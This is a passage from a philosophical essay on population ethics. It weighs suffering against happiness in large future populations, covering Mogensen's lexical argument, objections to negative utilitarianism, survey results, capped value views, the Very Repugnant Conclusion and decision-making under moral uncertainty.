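X + Y + n lousy lives ≻ X + Y + one tortured life

Transitivity then gives

X ≻ X + Y + one tortured life

Since Y can be as large and as happy as we like, no number of good lives compensates for adding one tortured life.

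Mogensen doesn't insist that we accept this conclusion. He explores which principles a critic would have to give up to avoid it, partly because it seems to favour extinction. He can't take giving up transitivity seriously. If we give up separability, whether we should have children could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Completeness is easier to doubt, since some populations may not be comparable. But even without it, the other principles imply that some number of tortured lives can't be compensated for, and even if that number were ten billion, it would be a tiny fraction of a very large future population.

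That leaves the other two principles. A critic who drops the priority of torture would most naturally accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough number of lousy lives is worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony. Anyone who evaluates whole populations by H − S must already accept this.

A critic who drops the outweighing principle must say that some lives are so good that adding them justifies adding any number of lousy lives. They could give each life two scores, one for what is deeply important, such as autonomy, and one for more trivial goods and bads. The second score would matter only when the first scores are tied. An excellent life might be (1, 0) and a lousy one (0, −1). One excellent life and a trillion lousy ones then add up to (1, −1,000,000,000,000), which is better than (0, 0).

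Mogensen thinks this matters for animals today. He suggests that if broilers and most short-lived wild animals have lives that aren't worth living, those lives may fall only slightly short, so their enormous numbers might not outweigh the best human lives. But this depends on a guess about how bad those lives are. If the distressed accountants' lives were much worse than lousy, they would have a negative first score, and their numbers would count in full.

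The priority of torture is itself a lexical claim about two kinds of bad life, so the sequence argument applies to it directly. Anyone who finds that argument convincing has no reason to accept Mogensen's conclusion. His proof is a greater challenge to the many people who think that no number of slightly bad lives could be worse than billions of tortured ones, but that enough happiness can make up for anything. To keep both beliefs, they must accept that some lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones, or give up separability or transitivity.

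### Objections to negative utilitarianism

Ord objects that counting only suffering makes people indifferent to enormous losses. He imagines a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, that is about to decline into a world whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes. If nobody suffers in either world, an absolute negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent the decline. Ajantaival could reply that real people would grieve for what they had lost, but Ord's example assumes that nobody suffers. Anyone who counts only suffering has to accept that nothing of independent value would be lost in the decline.

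Letting happiness break ties solves this problem, but not a related one. Someone in the utopia might prick her thumb on a thorn while smelling a rose, and think the scent was well worth it. If preventing any suffering takes priority over happiness, it would be right to reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes to prevent the prick. This is a convincing objection to giving priority to every pain, but views that give priority only to extreme suffering avoid it.

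Ord's main objection to every form of negative utilitarianism is that it can make things worse for everyone. Suppose each person can accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, both measured by their effect on her own wellbeing, and everyone wants to accept. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness (k = 3), the trade is worth 10 − 15 = −5 per person, so on this view it is wrong. Ord thinks people make such trades constantly, for example when they exercise or run for a bus to get to the theatre on time.

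Knutsson doubts that these examples involve trading suffering for happiness. A healthy person may not suffer when she runs for a bus, and exercise prevents illness, so even someone who wanted only to minimise her own suffering might exercise. This answers the everyday cases well, but it doesn't address the case with stipulated units.

Ord also argues that if most lives contain more suffering than happiness once suffering is given extra weight, then murder usually benefits the victim and the best health service saves the fewest lives. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that someone can give more weight to suffering and also hold other values that rule out killing. Knutsson adds that critics have long made a similar objection to H − S, which seems to allow someone to kill everyone painlessly and replace them with equally happy people.

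Some people drawn to negative utilitarianism may care most about whoever is worst off. Ord proposes testing this with a choice between sparing a very fortunate person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. If you would rather help the wretched person, you care at least partly about people with bad lives, not only about relieving suffering.

### Within one life and across lives

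A person who has a painful operation so that she can dance again gets the benefit herself, but she would get nothing if her suffering only let someone else dance. The philosopher John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarians overlook this difference and treat society as one large person. Philosophers call this point the separateness of persons. Karl Popper, whose remarks inspired the term "negative utilitarianism", similarly wrote that we should never try "to balance anybody's misery against somebody else's happiness".

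This difference suggests an answer to Ord's main objection. We could use H − S within each life and apply the extra weight only to lives that are bad overall. In Ord's case, everyone who accepts the trade gains 5 units and nobody ends up with a bad life, so the trade is good. But a life that totals −5 would still count as −15. Mogensen's threshold also applies to whole lives, so it allows any trade that leaves a person's life worth living.

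This answer has a problem too. If a digital worker endures an hour of torture and then enjoys a million happy hours, the total for her life is good despite the torture. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* (2023) questions whether enough good can always offset bad, even within one life. The worker might agree to the hour beforehand and be glad of it afterwards, but beg for it to stop while it lasts. It is hard to say which of her judgements should count, and adding up her good and bad hours doesn't settle it.

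The separateness of persons also weakens the sequence argument, since no one person experiences all 10⁹⁹ aches. But we could avoid this objection by applying the argument to a single very long life, making the torment slightly milder at each step and having the same person endure it ten times as long.

The separateness of persons does not by itself give suffering more weight than happiness. If we apply it strictly, we also can't add up the pains of different people, which makes it hard to explain why torturing a million people is worse than torturing one.

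Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" is the usual test of whether some people's joy can make up for another person's suffering. The joy of a whole city depends on keeping one starving child locked in a filthy room, and some citizens leave when they learn of this. Many readers sympathise with them, which might suggest that no amount of joy makes up for such misery. Mogensen thinks readers object to using the child for other people's benefit. He imagines a version in which the child lives in a distant country and her misery doesn't cause the city's happiness, but rescuing her would destroy that happiness. In this version, he no longer feels that the joy is insufficient. Mayerfeld says his own intuition about a similar case stays the same when the case is changed in this way.

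Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* objects that the child's suffering, though horrific, is far from the worst possible, and that destroying a happy city seems wrong for independent reasons. It would be fairer to ask whether to create both the city and the child in an empty world. That question also suits s-risks better, because most of the minds at stake don't exist yet.

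### How people trade happy lives against unhappy ones

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports online studies that asked several groups of Americans about weighing happiness against suffering. In one study, 474 people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some of whom constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, participants wanted about 76 per cent to be happy, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one, before they would say it was better for the world to exist than not. Others imagined that every inhabitant had both kinds of experience, and they wanted 75 per cent of each life to be happy. So participants didn't seem to require more happiness when it went to different people from those who suffered, although the separateness of persons would suggest a higher requirement in that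 case.

Because torture might be more intense than falling in love, the 278 participants in another study read instead about mild good and bad feelings of exactly equal intensity. They were told that an hour of each would cancel out for the person who had them. The averages fell to 62 per cent across people and 60 per cent within a life, or about 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants answered either 50 or 51, the answers that H − S implies.

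These ratios are not good estimates of k. A further study with 356 participants used a scale on which mild feelings were 1 unit from neutral and extreme ones were 100. The table shows the average answers and, assuming participants took the scale literally, the value of k at which H − kS would be zero.

| Happiness and suffering | Share who must be happy | Implied k |
|---|---|---|
| Both extreme | 72% | 2.6 |
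| Both mild | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82% | 0.05 |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 62% | 162 |

Nobody who traded happiness against suffering at a fixed rate would give all four answers. Participants apparently noticed which feelings were stronger but didn't scale their answers in proportion, much as people offer about the same amount of money to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. Averages also hide thresholds. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness compensates for torture would have to answer 100 per cent, and the average combines that answer with everyone else's.

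Changing the question can remove the asymmetry or make it much larger. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million people who were neither happy nor unhappy. Participants rated adding an extremely happy person about as good as adding an extremely unhappy one was bad. But the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a result in which people would press a button to create a new world only if it had roughly 100 or more happy people for each unhappy one. Pressing the button would make them responsible for the unhappy people, so their answer may reflect a reluctance to cause harm as well as a judgement about which world is better.

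Surveys can't show which rule is correct, since most people could be mistaken. But they do undermine the claims that H − S is common sense and that most people reject compensation altogether. The fall in the ratio from 3:1 to about 1.5:1 suggests that part of the asymmetry comes from beliefs about how intense pain is, though the second study also used mild feelings instead of extreme ones. Any part of the ratio that comes from how evolution shaped human pain wouldn't apply to digital minds whose pains and pleasures were equally strong.

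## What cosmic numbers do to the weighing

Suppose the future will contain 10²⁰ lives, of which one in a million are lives of torment and the rest are happy. That proportion sounds small, but it amounts to 10¹⁴ tormented lives, which sounds horrifying and is about a thousand times the number of humans who have lived so far.

Under H − kS, the rule that gives suffering k times the weight of happiness, only the proportion matters. If a share q of N lives are tormented, and each torment is as bad as each happy life is good, the total value is

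N(1 − q) − kNq

N multiplies both terms, so it can't change the sign. The future is good unless k is greater than (1 − q)/q, which here is about a million, and the same would be true of a single town with a million inhabitants.

A tormented life could be much worse than a happy life is good. If it is 1,000 times as bad, k only has to exceed about 1,000 for the suffering in this future to outweigh the happiness. In a footnote to Forethought's collected edition, MacAskill guesses that, given our uncertainty about morality, bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. With k at 10, the happiness would still outweigh the suffering by a factor of 100.

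### When goods stop adding up

Size matters if the value of goods has a limit. Suppose all the happiness in the world is worth at most B = 10¹² units, while each tormented life always subtracts 1.

| Lives | Tormented lives | Value without a cap | Value with goods capped at 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ | about 10¹⁰ | about 10¹⁰ |
| 10¹⁵ | 10⁹ | about 10¹⁵ | about 10¹² |
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹² | about 10¹⁸ | 0 |
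| 10²⁰ | 10¹⁴ | about 10²⁰ | about −10¹⁴ |

Once goods reach the cap B, the total value is B − qN, which turns negative when the population N exceeds B/q, or 10¹⁸ lives. Beyond that point, a larger population with the same share of tormented lives is worse. With Newberry's 10⁴⁴ digital minds, the total would be positive only if fewer than one in 10³² were tormented.

Uncapped views favour extreme gambles, which is one reason to accept a cap. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people living in and around our solar system. If value keeps rising in proportion to resources, a 0.001 per cent chance of an almost ideal future across the universe, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of this utopia.

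They then ask how easily a future could achieve at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach, and find that the answer depends on whether we cap the goods and then subtract the bads, as in the table, or subtract first and cap the result. With 10²⁰ lives, the first method gives about −10¹⁴, while the second gives the maximum score of 10¹².

Subtracting first leads to a strange tipping point. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by enough galaxies of joy, the total would be zero and the future would be no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make it at least half as good as the best possible future.

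Capping goods separately avoids this but makes the view extremely sensitive to bads. If a utopia around one star achieves half the maximum value, and goods and bads count equally, then one star system of misery among 10²² happy ones would remove half the value. If bads are capped too, then in a world already full of misery, a small benefit could justify adding any amount of further misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that implication and consider capped goods with uncapped bads perhaps the least implausible view of this type.

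A cap might instead apply to the whole universe, including any aliens. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that humanity's contribution would then be so small a part of the total that its value would rise almost in proportion to its size. But each happy life could still add very little value. Suppose a quantity G of goods has value B(1 − e^(−G/B)), where B is the cap, and aliens have produced goods equal to 20 times B. Another happy life, worth one unit without the cap, then adds about two billionths of a unit. If bads have no cap, one torment of the same size outweighs nearly 500 million such lives.

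### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Adding up welfare without a cap has its own unwelcome results. One is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, describes a harsher version, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On this version, for any population with excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, a population made up of those terrible lives and enough lives barely worth living would be better than the excellent one.

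Suppose ten billion excellent lives are worth 100 each, for a total of 10¹². The alternative contains 10¹⁴ terrible lives at −100 each, for a total of −10¹⁶, and many slightly good lives at 0.01 each. Just over 10¹⁸ slightly good lives make the alternative better. Arrhenius suggests that someone might reject this result by giving more weight to suffering, but no finite weight is enough. If suffering counts ten times as much (k = 10), the alternative needs about ten times as many slightly good lives.

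This is closer to the forecasts than it sounds. An economy of digital workers at subsistence might consist mostly of lives barely worth living, with a minority in torment. Anyone who ranks futures by H − S would prefer a large enough economy of this kind to a small, wonderful society.

Arrhenius proves that no ranking of populations can satisfy five conditions, one of which is slightly stronger than avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The others seem modest. Under one of them, for example, giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones matters at least as much as making one other person slightly better off. Someone who counts only suffering would reject this condition if the other person is in torment. Knutsson doesn't accept that population ethics has no satisfactory theory, and thinks people disagree partly because some require a theory to let happiness counterbalance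 other people's suffering.

Spears and Budolfson (2019), in *Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion*, offer what seems to be the best defence of adding up welfare. They argue that rival views have equally repugnant results once we include people whom the choice doesn't affect. Even maximising average welfare, which people usually think avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, can favour many barely good lives over a few very good ones. If 1,000 people already exist with welfare of −10 each, adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about −8.9, but adding 100,000 people at 0.01 raises it to about −0.09.

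Spears and Budolfson conclude that avoiding repugnance can't be a test of theories, because every ranking in population economics has repugnant implications in some cases. The journal version, *Repugnant Conclusions* (2021), claims this only of a large set of rankings that people thought avoided repugnance. The 2019 proof also assumes that rankings don't jump when welfare changes by a tiny amount, which isn't true of lexical views.

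Ajantaival (2022), in *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant*, accepts that views on which only bads count have repugnant results too. On such a view, if many small pains can add up to a large one, it can be better to create any number of terrible lives to relieve a slight discomfort for enough other people. But he thinks it is worse to create terrible lives to make people who are already blissful slightly happier, which H − S also allows. He adds that on H − S, each "barely good" life could contain unbearable suffering if it also contained enough bliss.

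That is a real difference, but I doubt it settles the matter. The person with slight discomfort and the blissful person both gain very little, and someone else has to live a terrible life so that they can gain it.

### Whether happy lives count in favour of creating them

Many people think that a child's certain misery would be a strong reason not to have her, but that her happiness wouldn't be a reason to have her. Philosophers call this the Asymmetry. Jan Narveson made a similar point in 1973: we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

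If this is right, the 10²⁰ happy lives in the opening example may do nothing to justify creating the 10¹⁴ tormented ones, whatever the value of k. One argument for this view is that a person who never exists doesn't miss her happiness, whereas a tormented person does suffer. Ajantaival also quotes Peter Singer, who compares a new preference to a debt. Satisfying the preference cancels the debt but leaves nobody better off than if the debt had never existed.

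If nobody benefits when we create a happy person, it is hard to explain why anyone benefits when we avoid creating a miserable one, since a person who never exists doesn't enjoy her escape from misery. A defender can reply that we have a reason not to create the miserable person because she would have a legitimate complaint if we did. That reason doesn't depend on a benefit to someone who never exists.

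"Neutral" also can't mean "equally good". If a world without Anna were exactly as good as both a world where she is fairly happy and one where she is very happy, those two worlds would be equally good, but the one where she is very happy is better. Defenders of neutrality usually say instead that the world without Anna isn't fully comparable with the other two.

They must also decide whether a happy life can offset a miserable one. If it can't, having children seems wrong, because any child might have a terrible life. The most plausible version of their view therefore allows some offsetting but denies that happiness alone is a reason to create anyone. On that version, the 10²⁰ happy lives might justify the tormented ones, so the question is again how much weight suffering should get.

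### The problem of astronomical atrocity

In *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Magnus Vinding describes a future in which a relatively small minority, but still perhaps trillions of beings, live in extreme and constant suffering. He calls the question of whether anything could outweigh this the "Astronomical Atrocity Problem". He argues that people who want a very large future rarely face this question directly, and complains that MacAskill's discussion of population ethics doesn't raise it. He points out that someone could think more happiness is always good and still deny that it can make up for such lives.

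The best reply is that the number of tormented people is astronomical only because the total population is. Suppose it would be good to create one isolated town with 999,999 happy people and one tormented person. It should then be equally good to create a second town, and a third, since none of them affects the others. After 10¹⁴ towns, we have the future from the opening example.

To resist this, we have to say either that the first town was already bad or that later towns are worse because of the earlier ones. The capped view takes the second option. After about a million towns, happiness has reached its cap, so each further town subtracts 1. But it is odd for a town's value to depend on distant towns its inhabitants will never hear about.

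Vinding's arguments fit the first option better. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, he considers the common view that a pleasure is worth some suffering if the person who experiences both thinks so. He says this view fails when someone judges her suffering so unbearable that no amount of happiness could ever outweigh it. If we take her judgement as final, one tormented person makes the town bad, however many happy neighbours she has.

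However, people can also make extreme judgements about joy. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Dostoevsky, who said a person could give up ten years of life, or perhaps all of it, for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic episodes. They doubt he would have made the trade. If we discount his judgement because ecstasy distorted it, we should at least ask whether agony distorts judgement too. But Dostoevsky was offering his own years, whereas the happy people in the town would rely on someone else's pain.

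### The empty world

Some of these views imply that an empty world would be better than ours, or than almost any world people are likely to build, which is the usual objection to them. The objection is a thought experiment about which outcomes a theory ranks highest, not a proposal to bring about such a world.

H − S also ranks an empty world above any world with more suffering than happiness, so the objection doesn't apply only to views that give priority to suffering. The complaint against those views must be that they require too little suffering to rank the empty world higher, since a few tormented lives, or even a pinprick, are enough.

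Mogensen's threshold view faces the objection because, on that view, no number of good lives can make up for a sufficiently terrible one. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper notes that we could set the threshold at misery so extreme that we can't be sure anyone will ever experience it. Cosmic numbers make this reply much weaker. If each life has a one-in-a-trillion chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a population of ten billion has about a 1 per cent chance of containing such a life. The expected number of such lives in a population of 10²⁰ is 100 million.

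The Institute's second, stronger reply is that a theory about which populations are better doesn't by itself determine what we should do, so someone can accept Mogensen's ranking and still hold other values that rule out killing. This answers the worry about conduct, but someone who thinks a happy civilisation with one tormented member is better than nothing will still object to the ranking.

Ajantaival tries to weaken that reaction. He says that when we imagine losing a flourishing world, we picture people who help and love one another, and we may be responding to what they do for others. To test this, he suggests imagining happy people who will never affect anyone else, and assuming that we will forget our decision as soon as we make it. He then sees nothing repugnant in not creating them. Others will probably still feel that something good would be missing, and the test gives no way to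 show that they are mistaken.

### Imposing risks on others

So far we have compared futures whose contents we know. In practice people have to choose without knowing whether the future will be wonderful or terrible, and many are cautious about such gambles. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* compares a nature reserve certain to attract ten new bird species with one that has a 60 per cent chance of attracting 20 and a 40 per cent chance of attracting none. The second would attract 12 on average, but many people would choose the first, and that doesn't seem unreasonable.

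One simple cautious rule is to imagine drawing twice from a gamble and value it at the average of the worse draw. The chance that both draws give 20 species is 0.6² = 36 per cent, so the second reserve is worth only 7.2 species.

Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that such caution creates a problem for people who want to secure a long and happy future. Anything that makes a long future more likely will also make a long and miserable future somewhat more likely. Suppose a happy future is worth 1, a miserable one −1 and extinction 0. If survival has a 60 per cent chance of being happy and a 40 per cent chance of being miserable, its average value is 0.2. But on the cautious rule its value is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, which is worse than extinction. Survival is better than extinction on this rule only if the chance of a happy future is above about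 71 per cent.

Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he says many readers will take the result as a reason to reject its assumptions, and he remains agnostic. Mogensen traces part of the argument to the philosopher Lara Buchak, who thinks we should avoid risk by default when choosing for others, especially future people. Critics reply that we don't have to defer to other people's attitudes to risk, and that different choices would bring different people into existence, so there is no fixed group to defer to.

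Making the future larger doesn't change this result if everyone shares the same fate, because it multiplies the good and bad outcomes equally, but it does change the result if fates are independent. With 100 star systems, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of being happy, about 60 will be happy and 40 miserable, and the cautious value is about +14. If one ruler or one competitive process determines the fate of all 100, the cautious value is −28. Being cautious therefore gives us a reason not to let any single event determine how everyone lives.

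Another objection to gambling with future lives is that nobody can ask the people involved for consent. Knutsson lists this lack of consent, and the risks people face by existing, among the considerations against creating them. The objection is stronger when the gain is a pure benefit, which makes someone better off without saving anyone from harm. A rescuer may break an unconscious driver's arm to pull her out of a burning car, but not to make her a better chess player. And if 10¹⁴ beings are tormented so that others can live happily, the tormented beings don't receive the benefit.

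The best reply appeals to what each being would have accepted beforehand. People accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for something as ordinary as a long drive. Someone who didn't know which of the 10²⁰ lives would be hers might accept a one-in-a-million risk of torment in exchange for an almost certain happy life, though torment may be worse than death. If everyone would accept this gamble, it seems fair to each of them, however many there are.

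But this works only if everyone faces the same risk. In most scenarios where competition causes suffering, we can predict which group the victims will belong to. Nobody who knew she would be one of the distressed accountants would accept the arrangement because the accountants' owners would be happy.

### Choosing between moral views

Few people are certain which of these views is right. We could average their verdicts, weighting each view by how plausible we find it, but Moorhouse and MacAskill show that the result depends heavily on how we put the views on the same scale.

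They compare two plans. The cautious plan has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of an almost ideal future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70 per cent chance of an almost ideal future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. In one of their illustrations, the outcomes have the following values under three views, with extinction at zero.

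| View | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Worst future |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap on goods or bads | 1 | 0.0001 | −1 |
| Cap on both | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Cap on goods only | 1 | 0.8 | −10,000 |

If we find the views equally plausible, and treat the two extreme outcomes as the best and worst possible futures, the cautious plan averages about 0.5 and the ambitious one about −333. The ambitious plan scores lower because the third view assigns such a large negative value to the worst future.

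But the first and third views both let bads add up without limit, so we could assume that they agree on how bad the worst future is. We then have to multiply all the first view's values by 10,000, so the cautious plan now scores about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no strong conclusions from these comparisons, which seems wise.

Reducing torment may avoid some of this difficulty, since torment is bad on most moral views. H − S, the capped view, lexical views and the Asymmetry all favour preventing a tormented life if doing so has no other effect. They differ on how many happy lives it would be worth giving up to do so. On H − S it would be worth giving up one, if the torment is as bad as a happy life is good, but on a lexical view there may be no limit. Cautious rules like the one above also favour making misery less likely in whatever future comes about.

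Even this agreement isn't universal, because some people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns that present agreement may not last. People with different moral views can all support better health today because health helps with almost any aim. As technology lets them pursue their exact ideals, those ideals may diverge, as two people who set off in slightly different directions end up far apart after 100 miles. But agreement about torment may last longer than agreement about health, since most views treat torment as bad in itself.

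People who don't know which view is right could also try to keep their options open. MacAskill uses the term "viatopia" for a state of the world that lets society steer towards a very good future without deciding in advance what that future should be. It would have a low risk of permanent catastrophe, room for many moral views, and careful ways of making large decisions.

Suppose a vast settled future is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 on the correct view. Committing to settlement now has an expected value of zero. Waiting until we know the answer, and settling only if it is favourable, has an expected value of 0.5. If waiting has only a 20 per cent chance of leading people to find the answer and act on it, and they otherwise settle anyway, its expected value is 0.1.

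Extinction would end this chance to learn, so people who want to keep their options open have a reason to prevent it even if they suspect the future will be bad.
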